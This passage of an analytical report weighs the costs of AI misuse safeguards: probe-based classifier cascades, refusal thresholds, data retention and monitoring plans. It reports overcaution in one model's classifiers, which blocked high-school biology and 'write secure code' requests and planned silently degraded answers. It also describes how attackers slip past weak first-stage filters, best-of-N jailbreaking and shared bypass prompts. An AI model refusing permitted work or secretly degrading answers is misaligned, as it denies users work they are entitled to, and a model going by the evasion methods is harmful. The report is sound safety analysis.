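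The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining computing, so reducing the computing used by the second stage could not have saved much more. Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no computing.

### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and normally has no further use for them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

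z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The main model has already processed the text, so the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

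A single token's score is unreliable because one odd word can push it up. The system blocks or escalates as soon as the score crosses a threshold, so one spike anywhere in a long conversation would cause a false alarm. During training, the researchers therefore average the score, z, over the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens in a crime novel score −4 and the name of a poison scores +8. The name alone gives a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of the 16 scores is −3.25, which gives less than 4%. If every token in a passage of real instructions scores +2, the average is also +2, which gives 88%.

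Averaging over too many tokens also makes detection worse, because a short dangerous passage gets lost in the harmless text around it. Anthropic got its best results with a window of about 16 tokens. Google DeepMind's team, working separately, chose a window of 10 tokens for one of its best probes. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that mixes each new score into the previous average, so the system stores only one number.

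As with the 2025 classifiers, each training example has only one label, even if most of its text is harmless. The researchers give the most weight in training to tokens where the probe's score is high, so harmless openings have little effect and confident false alarms in harmless exchanges have a large one. In their tests, this weighting worked better than the blending formula from the 2025 paper.

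### Reusing the main model's computation

Anthropic had studied probes and similar shortcuts a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several monitors for detecting biological weapons requests. They trained the monitors on about 70,000 machine-written prompts and tested them on about 4,000 disguised requests, 2,500 inputs from earlier red-teaming, and a set of harmless prompts.

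The researchers assigned an overhead of 0.1% to one monitor, a linear probe, and 4.25% to another, a copy of the main model's last layer retrained to recognise harmful requests. These figures are illustrative, because the true ones would reveal confidential details of Anthropic's models. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier with a 25% overhead. The best probes did better than a separate classifier with a 2% overhead and worse than one with a 9% overhead. As the first stage in a cascade, each monitor cut the computing needed to use a full-sized model as the classifier by more than a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy.

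These tests used a fixed set of attacks written by people who did not know about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade may create a new vulnerability, because a prompt that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. Anthropic's later prize programme is better evidence about this risk, since participants attacked a live system that had a probe as its first stage.

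That system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage. In laboratory tests on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, an earlier probe, used alone, almost matched the Haiku classifier. But it flagged more harmless science questions, so a probe is better suited to selecting exchanges for a second check than to refusing them. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

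In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The last row of the table follows from the compute formula. If the earlier cascade's 27.8 was 43.3% of the compute needed to run its second stage on every exchange, the full amount was about 64. The new cascade's first stage uses nearly no compute, so the total is 5.5% of 64, or about 3.5.

If the older system added 23.7% to the main model's computing, the new one, which uses 3.5% as much as the older system, adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar figure of "~1%". This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. At list prices, the older classifiers would have added 4.8% to the cost of a model as expensive as Claude 3 Opus, and the new system would add less than 0.2%.

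### What the cheap figures leave out

The operation count for a probe covers only the arithmetic. Software also has to copy the activations out of the main model, hold them in memory and move them to wherever the probe runs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of several detectors, lists a near-zero overhead for its own probe-like method. The paper calls this figure a lower bound because it excludes these three tasks, which the audit did not measure.

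Probes also shift some of the cost from computing to engineering. A developer has to retrain them and build them into the software that runs the main model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, such as large collections of code. Training on long prompts would have raised their training costs more than tenfold, so they redesigned the probes instead. A business that rents a model through the internet usually cannot see the activations, so it has to use separate classifiers.

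Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini models instructed to do the same job, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Their cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that customers use.

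These comparisons show how much less computing one classifier uses than another, but not how much Google's defences add to the computing Gemini uses. They also don't show that defences that use little computing are robust. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Checking for cyber misuse could also take more computing than checking for weapons misuse. Harmful cyber requests look much like security work and everyday programming, so a first stage set to miss few of them may have to pass more traffic to the next stage. If the first stage used almost no computing itself, passing on 30% of traffic instead of 5.5% would make the whole cascade use more than five times as much. None of Anthropic's overhead figures covers the cyber classifiers it introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026.

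### Why other figures are higher

In January 2026, the same month as the second paper, Anthropic's chief executive gave a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers against biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. He gave this cost as a reason companies might be tempted to remove them.

Both figures could be correct. Amodei was describing "some models", presumably those where the share is highest, while the 1% figure is for traffic on one of Anthropic's most expensive models. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. For example, if the newest cascade guarded a model as small as its own second stage, checking 5.5% of traffic would add about 5.5% to the cost.

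Timing may also explain part of the gap. The newest cascade was still in a trial on live traffic in December 2025, so some models may have had older classifiers that used more computing when Amodei wrote. He may also have counted costs that the paper leaves out, such as spare machines. Amodei gave no calculation, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. For a developer setting a budget, 5% is probably the safer figure, because it describes defences in regular use rather than the best result from a research project.

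In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI reports an even larger share, saying that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. This reasoning is done by Safety Reasoner, an internal model that judges whether content breaks a written policy. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes far more computing than producing a single score. OpenAI accepts the extra computing because it can change the policy without retraining the model. It often begins a launch with strict rules and heavy checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns what the risks are.

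Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the 16% covers Safety Reasoner's checks of images, videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2, and conversations about self-harm. For text, OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which small classifiers pick out sensitive subjects such as biology. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A filter that looks for biology has to flag ordinary biology homework too, so it probably sends more harmless traffic than a jailbreak filter to the stage that uses more computing.

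OpenAI and Amodei give the defences' computing as a share of a total, whereas Anthropic's papers give it as a percentage added to the main model's computing. If the rest of the total is the computing used without the defence, a 16% share is equivalent to an overhead of 19%. That is close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first design, which suggests that Anthropic's early classifiers did not use an unusually large amount of computing for their time.

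The Indian Express reported that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Some of that went on training models, so treating it all as inference gives an upper limit on what defences cost. A defence with a 1% overhead on every model would cost at most about 0.5% of revenue, Amodei's 5% at most 2.8%, and a 23.7% overhead at most 10.5%. A cost of 0.5% of revenue is too small to explain much of a price difference between rivals, but 10.5% could wipe out a thin profit margin.

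Small models are also getting cheaper, which lowers the cost of even the simplest design. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens read, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that price, the two classifiers from 2025 would have added about 3% to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 23.7%. Anthropic does not say that it uses Haiku 5.5 as a classifier. The percentage added also falls only if small models get cheaper faster than the models they guard.

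### How long customers wait

Customers may notice a delay even when the defences use little computing. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) breaks the total wait into the time to check the message, write the answer and check the answer, plus any time spent sending text to a classifier on another machine. It cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different classifiers, excluding network time.

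Most separate classifiers of moderate size seem to fall near the bottom of that range. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. A probe that reused the main model's computation took about 4 milliseconds. Llama Guard 3, a freely available classifier from Meta, took 32 milliseconds in the audit of detectors. These are laboratory measurements on small models, and a developer serving millions of people could get quite different results.

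Developers can hide much of the delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small classifier can read the user's message at the same time as the main model, so the first word of the answer need not arrive later. The delay from checking the answer is harder to hide, because a separate classifier cannot read a token until the main model has produced it. A cascade adds a longer wait only for the few exchanges that reach its second stage. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after the user has begun to receive an answer. This removes the wait, but the user may see something harmful before OpenAI can intervene.

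A delay of 70 milliseconds hardly matters to someone reading a chat reply, but the delays add up when a model works as an agent and calls itself or other programs hundreds of times to finish a task. Over 200 calls, they would total 14 seconds if none of the checks overlapped with other work.

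## What do blocked harmless requests cost?

A defence that uses little computing can still be expensive if it turns away paying customers. Harmful requests are rare, so most of what a strict classifier blocks is likely to be harmless. How much it blocks depends on the threshold the developer sets.

### Choosing the threshold

A classifier blocks requests that score above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes time to build. Until it is ready, the developer has to trade one kind for the other.

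One way to choose is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering a harmful request does damage H on average, and blocking a harmless one costs C. Blocking is then worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). If a wrongly blocked request costs $1 and a harmful answer does $10,000 of damage on average, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Almost every request near that threshold is harmless. The dollar figures are invented, and H is very hard to estimate, because most harmful answers probably lead to nothing while a few could contribute to a catastrophe.

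Blocking a safety margin of probably harmless requests also makes jailbreaks less useful. Imagine that dangerous requests score 80 or more out of 100. If the developer blocks only those requests, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score by five points may succeed. If it blocks everything scoring 50 or more, the jailbreak must lower the score by more than 30 points. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had unlocked only requests that were ambiguous or inside Fable 5's safety margin, and not the core harmful behaviours it aims to block.

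Sending a blocked request to a fallback model reduces C, because the customer still gets an answer. If this cut the cost of a wrong block from $1 to 10 cents, the threshold in the example would drop to about 1 in 100,000. A developer with a good fallback can therefore set a wider margin, and may interrupt more harmless work than a developer that refuses outright.

### Why a low refusal rate still means mostly false refusals

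Suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks 0.05% of requests blocks 500 per million, of which at least 490 (98%) are harmless. At a block rate of 0.38%, it blocks 3,800, of which at least 3,790 are harmless. If it caught all 10 harmful requests at the higher rate and eight at the lower rate, the higher rate would block about 1,650 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught.

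Both rates come from Anthropic's papers on its weapons classifiers, but they measure slightly different things. Sharma and colleagues describe 0.38% as the increase in refusals after they added their classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the same figure a refusal rate and compare it with the 0.05% of requests that their final system flagged in a month of tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike the increase, the flag rate includes requests that the model would have refused anyway.

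The later paper also makes a closer comparison, using its own version of the older system, which refused 0.073% of live requests. Compared with that version, the final system reduced refusals by about a third, not by the 87% that the headline figures imply. Two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system blocked somewhat more ordinary traffic than the intermediate system just before it, but used about an eighth of the computing. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences between them may not mean much.

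All these rates are for classifiers that screen only for help with CBRN weapons. A developer that blocks such a narrow range of subjects can keep false refusals very low. It blocks more harmless requests when it decides that ordinary professional work in a field is also too dangerous to allow.

### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic made that decision for biology when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Its earlier models had blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its newest models could do laboratory design work. In one test, they outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, so at launch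 the company blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

The resulting blocks had little to do with weapons. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and getting a downgrade. The same question worked normally a day or so later. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in *Fable 5* that many researchers saw the model decline harmless biology questions, though it named none of the researchers.

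A small test by an unnamed author, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the blocks were. The author took 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and gave them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120. Fable's classifiers blocked:

- all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes
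- 11 of 15 in virology
- 9 of 15 in college chemistry
- 8 of 15 in college medicine
- none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

The overall rate of 36% means little, because the author chose half of the subjects for their closeness to biology and chemistry. The result for high-school biology is more informative, because the classifier blocked all 15 questions, which would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78%. It also blocked high-school biology more often than virology, even though virology is closer to the dangerous material, so it was probably reacting to biology in general. The author warns that the rates apply only to the time of testing and that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time.

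Anthropic switched to a retrained classifier in August, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The company says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. If so, about that share of the biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary even by Anthropic's own standards.

Patients, students and doctors gained most from the update, since Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results and help with clinical tasks. Professional researchers gained much less because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of this work is hard to distinguish from weapons research even in principle. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and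 the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, used it for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower claim could be true even if researchers saw no improvement.

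### Security work and ordinary programming

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also made the safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than for any earlier model, and security workers noticed at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, who said the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

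Anthropic did not want these refusals. Its published categories list secure coding as benign, along with debugging, installing security patches, investigating break-ins and taking malicious software apart to see how it works. Blocks on such requests are mistakes or side effects of the margin. Complaints on social media show that the mistakes happened, but not how often.

The classifier that Anthropic trained in June, after the Amazon report, interrupted ordinary programming more often, but the company did not say how much more. According to Anthropic, the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its account is right, programmers put up with more interruptions to protect against something that attackers could already get elsewhere. Blocking more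 requests might still have made other, more serious jailbreaks harder to find.

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cyber safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because the comparison was with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which the June classifier had already made stricter. Some of the improvement may only have reversed that change. Anthropic also says the number fell partly because it decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked on purpose. That part of the reduction did not require a more accurate classifier.

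Some legitimate work remained blocked after the change. Fable 5.1 still sent penetration testing, the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and searches for flaws in compiled programs to weaker models. Security firms do all three at their clients' request. Anthropic appears to leave much of this work out of its count of false positives, because the classifier is meant to block it. The count therefore understates the disruption to professionals, since an intended block that stops an authorised job halfway disrupts the tester as much as a mistaken one would.

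In the newest figures, from November 2026, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two fields account for nearly all the blocks, the 55% overall drop implies that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Most biology research and high-risk security work still goes to weaker models.

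Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. If so, earlier classifiers blocked many harmless requests because they were not yet precise enough, and developers can expect to reduce these false refusals with further work. An outside test would have to measure robustness and false refusals together to confirm this.

### Do fallbacks affect fewer than 5% of sessions?

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure came from early data and included both harmful and harmless requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) repeated it to business customers without an independent check.

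The 5% figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% from Anthropic's research, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of requests. If a session contains 20 requests and each has the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, a 5% rate per session corresponds to about 0.26% per request. For sessions with 100 requests, it corresponds to about 0.05%. Real fallbacks probably cluster in certain conversations, so these conversions are rough.

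Outside testers reported much higher rates, which the education company DeepLearning.AI collected in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The table compares them with Anthropic's figure.

| Who measured | What they measured | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early customer sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
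| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's claim could still be true despite these results, because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary conversations do, and most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions. If 3% of customer sessions were about biology research and every one of them triggered a fallback, the average across all sessions could still be under 5%. Fallbacks mainly affect a few professions, and an average over all customers doesn't show how often people in those professions encounter them.

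Vals AI found the same pattern when it counted refusals as wrong answers. Fable 5's overall score on the Vals AI index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Safeguards that a law firm could reasonably ignore when choosing a model would therefore matter to a chemistry department.

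All of these measurements are of Anthropic's models, and nearly all date from around Fable 5's launch. A journalist writing in Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model", but did not base this on a measured comparison. A fair comparison with OpenAI's models would require sending the same harmless requests to each company's current product at about the same time and counting both refusals and fallbacks.

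### What customers lose when a weaker model answers

The GPQA result also shows how much a fallback can help. The higher score, 93.18%, includes Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 had refused. Opus therefore correctly answered at least 37% of the whole test. For a student asking about giraffes, the older model's answer is probably just as good, so the student loses almost nothing from the false refusal.

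The loss is greater on work that needs the stronger model. Anthropic's September announcement contains an unusually direct comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%, although Fable could hand blocked cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. The stricter safeguards reduced Fable's successes by about a twelfth, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself and some of the gap could be chance. A customer whose work rarely involves security would lose less. Fable still beat Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

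Fallbacks also help software less than they help people. Anthropic's apps normally switch models automatically, but a business that connects its software directly to Fable 5 gets a refusal unless it has turned the fallback on. Some automated uses of Claude Code also fail completely. In the test with exam questions, each block returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. The author warns that when several AI agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job.

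A business cannot fix this by adjusting the safeguards. Forrester points out that customers depend on a control that Anthropic operates, and that Anthropic can change its scope and sensitivity. A company might test Fable 5 thoroughly, build a product on it, and then find after an update that the model no longer handles part of the work. This happened to some programmers when the June classifier was introduced, although later updates made the safeguards less restrictive.

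### Hidden and visible downgrades

Anthropic told users when it sent a biology or cybersecurity request to a weaker model. For requests about building advanced AI models, it initially planned to give worse answers without telling the user, according to page 13 of a technical document released with Fable 5.

Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer test the model or use it for research without wondering whether they were getting its real answers. Anthropic reversed the policy the next evening. It said users would see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and businesses using its API would also get a reason.

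Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, describes a real trade-off. Attackers can study a visible block by changing a request until it gets through, so the developer needs a more robust classifier. Hidden blocks give attackers less to learn from, which Anthropic said let it target them more narrowly and launch quickly with very few false positives. It nevertheless concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

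Hidden downgrades may reduce the number of false refusals, but they make each one more harmful to the user. A programmer who sees a fallback can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who doesn't see it may spend hours looking for a mistake in their own work, or rely on a poor answer. Even customers who never trigger a hidden safeguard have reason to suspect one when they get an ordinary bad answer. Testers had some of the same trouble with visible downgrades, because Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer.

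Developers can avoid interrupting anyone by checking conversations afterwards. Since June, Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations and flag suspicious ones for later review, without blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, for Fable 5, the system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

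If that rate is the share of harmless conversations flagged, a million of them would produce about 10,000 false alarms. That would be a serious problem if the system blocked requests, but here the customer sees nothing. Instead, someone has to sort the alarms, and people whose conversations Anthropic keeps for investigation lose some privacy. Because the system reviews logs, it also acts too late to stop a dangerous answer.

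### How customers respond

Customers whose requests are blocked too often can take some of their work elsewhere. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. He gave no figures, and his business benefits when customers use several models. Anthropic responded to such complaints by saying it had been more conservative at first and was working to improve. At launch, it had said that it expected the blocks to frustrate people but accepted this to offer the model's other abilities sooner.

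Others can stay with Anthropic but switch models. Claude Opus 5 sends fewer cybersecurity requests to a fallback than Fable 5 does, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But a programmer who switches to Opus gives up some of the capability that made Fable attractive. Professionals can also apply for Mythos with fewer restrictions in their field, through vetting programmes that Anthropic had expanded by November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

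Some users may try to get around the blocks instead. Forrester predicted that the first document security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts that avoid its fallbacks. A defender with urgent, authorised work has a good reason to look for a jailbreak, and a technique that spreads among defenders can also reach attackers. A wider safety margin makes each jailbreak less useful but gives more people a reason to look for one.

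## What do identity checks, data retention and restricted release cost?

A developer can tolerate some successful jailbreaks if it catches the people responsible before they get enough help to do serious harm. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, explains how this could work even if later models were no harder to jailbreak. The developer can then do less work on preventing jailbreaks, but it needs identity checks and human reviewers, and users give up some privacy.

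### Catching the user instead of stopping every answer

The essay's main example is a small group of non-experts trying to make a biological weapon. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumes the group would need many hours of advice, and would therefore have to ask at least hundreds of questions. The developer removes the most dangerous biology from the main model's training data. People who need help with biology use a second model trained on the missing material, and they must prove who they are, for example with a passport. The second model might cost five times as much, which would discourage casual use and help pay for closer monitoring.

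Several AI monitors score every exchange with the second model. Some receive only part of the text or a paraphrase of it, so a single trick is less likely to get past them all. Human experts read the exchanges that score highest. The developer bans anyone they find seeking a weapon or attempting a jailbreak, and reports those seeking a weapon to the FBI.

Monitors can catch a user even if they miss most of the dangerous questions. Suppose a weapon takes 100 questions and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing the user. The chance of catching the user by the last question is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A classifier that only blocked 5% of the questions would be almost useless, because the user could reword the few it blocked.

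The chance of catching an attacker falls to 79% if they need to ask only 30 questions, and to 40% if they need only 10. The calculation also assumes that each question carries a separate risk, but an attacker who finds wording that fools every monitor can keep using it. If one attacker in ten had such a method, the overall chance of catching an attacker would fall from 99.4% to about 89%. Redwood Research hopes that bans would make the method hard to find, since an attacker can lose an account when an attempt fails. This only works if new accounts are hard to get, so the plan depends heavily on identity checks.

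Even if 99.4% of serious attackers were stopped, about one in 200 would get through. Redwood Research therefore suggests requiring the developer to improve its monitoring substantially or close the biology service if more than three FBI investigations are open at once.

This plan would save a developer much of the work of making classifiers withstand every new attack, but human review would cost more as use grew. In Redwood Research's example, experts read 0.1% of exchanges. If the biology model handled a million exchanges a day and each review took ten minutes, the developer would need about 21 specialists on eight-hour shifts. A biologist who sent 1,000 harmless questions would, on average, have one read by a stranger.

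Developers need a different plan for cyberattacks because they cannot easily remove hacking knowledge from a model that writes software. Redwood Research points out that criminals can already hire thousands of hackers, so a model mainly makes hacking cheaper. It suggests that a developer could keep damage below $100 million by limiting successful criminal requests to 100,000, assuming each causes about $1,000 of damage. This limit looks too high for a model like Mythos, which can write attack code for a known flaw in about half an hour.

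Cyber monitoring also has to cover the main model, which everybody uses. Redwood Research recognised that privacy concerns might block the plan, and thought developers should tell users not to expect privacy when using powerful models. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a milder version of this idea, and many business customers objected.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses had bought access to Claude with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models on 9 June, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It now required records to be kept for 30 days on every platform that sold these models, including other companies' cloud services. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

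Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look like a mistake or an isolated odd request, but the series is easy to recognise. Anthropic also hopes to spot espionage and extortion campaigns this way.

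Anthropic's staff could not normally read the records. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation, for instance after an automated system had flagged it. Each time they did, the system recorded it in a log they could not alter. Anthropic deleted most records after 30 days but could keep flagged ones for up to two years.

These limits did not solve the problem for banks, hospitals and law firms. A firm that lets another company store its sensitive data may have to notify every client, rewrite contracts and pass internal reviews. Some firms also have rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers would not have qualified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without showing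 why this had to be 30 days.

The best-known objection came from Microsoft, which also sells access to Claude. Babu (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, reported for Reuters on 10 June that Microsoft had restricted employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the rule. Reuters did not independently confirm the story, which came from unnamed sources who had spoken to The Verge, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, in The Free Press Journal, says the restriction applied to the list of models in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming tool. Microsoft's customers could still buy Fable 5, and its employees could still use other Claude models.

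*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of its data retention rule, but gives no number. It also says the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, chose not to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions. A developer that requires data retention can therefore lose independent test results as well as sales.

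Nobody appears to have measured how many sales Anthropic lost. Fable 5's early sales would be a poor guide because the government order took the model off the market three days after launch.

### Moving the records to the customer

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Fable 5.1. EFS still keeps the records for 30 days, but in cloud storage that the customer controls. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides which of its employees may read the records.

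The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the records. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, says in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the scans take 15 minutes. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen customer logins. A stolen login is hard to detect from one request, because the thief may make the same kinds of requests as the real user.

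When the software finds suspicious conversations, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the case lists the type of harm and the conversations' reference numbers, but not their text. The customer's team reads the conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot open the records behind it.

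Building this took time, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that customers may use this option for internal business applications, and that Anthropic can withdraw the option if they misuse it. The classifiers still check each request as it arrives. But Anthropic doesn't store these customers' prompts and answers for later review, so it has temporarily given up, for them, the pattern detection that it used to justify the June rule. The risk is probably lower than with anonymous users, since Anthropic knows who these customers are. However, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company had seen involved stolen business logins, and a thief using one of these customers' logins would also avoid later review.

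EFS is only partly rolled out. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately, and Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that EFS worked through Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. Businesses outside these arrangements that use a Fable or Mythos model are still subject to the original 30-day rule.

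Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read, write and move the records. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" compared with customers' other cloud storage fees. A rough calculation supports him. If a company used 10 billion tokens a day and each took up four bytes, 30 days of records would fill about 1.2 terabytes. Storing them would cost $30 a month at an assumed $0.025 per gigabyte, plus the charges for reading and moving the data. The same tokens would cost $30,000 a month even at $0.10 per million, the price of input to Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model.

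Staff to check the alerts will probably cost more. If a bank received 50 alerts a day and each took 20 minutes to investigate, it would need about two full-time reviewers. The actual number of reviewers could be much higher or lower, because Anthropic has not published a false alarm rate for EFS. The customer pays for this work instead of the developer, though a large bank may prefer that because its staff already have clearance to read the material.

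Anthropic also loses examples that would show what its classifiers miss, because it cannot use the customer's records to train them. It relies on the customer to investigate honestly, which is reasonable when the culprit is a thief, a rogue employee or an AI agent acting against instructions. But if a criminal group had set up the customer's business, the alert would go to the criminals. Anthropic would still learn that an alert had occurred and could act on the type of harm, but it could not read the conversations to check. It therefore has to be careful about which businesses it accepts.

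EFS also does not make the data completely private, because the scanning software must decrypt the records to read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that hackers can steal stored records and courts can demand them. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. It is unclear whether a court order in a lawsuit against Anthropic could cover records in a customer's cloud.

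### OpenAI's policy and pressure from rivals

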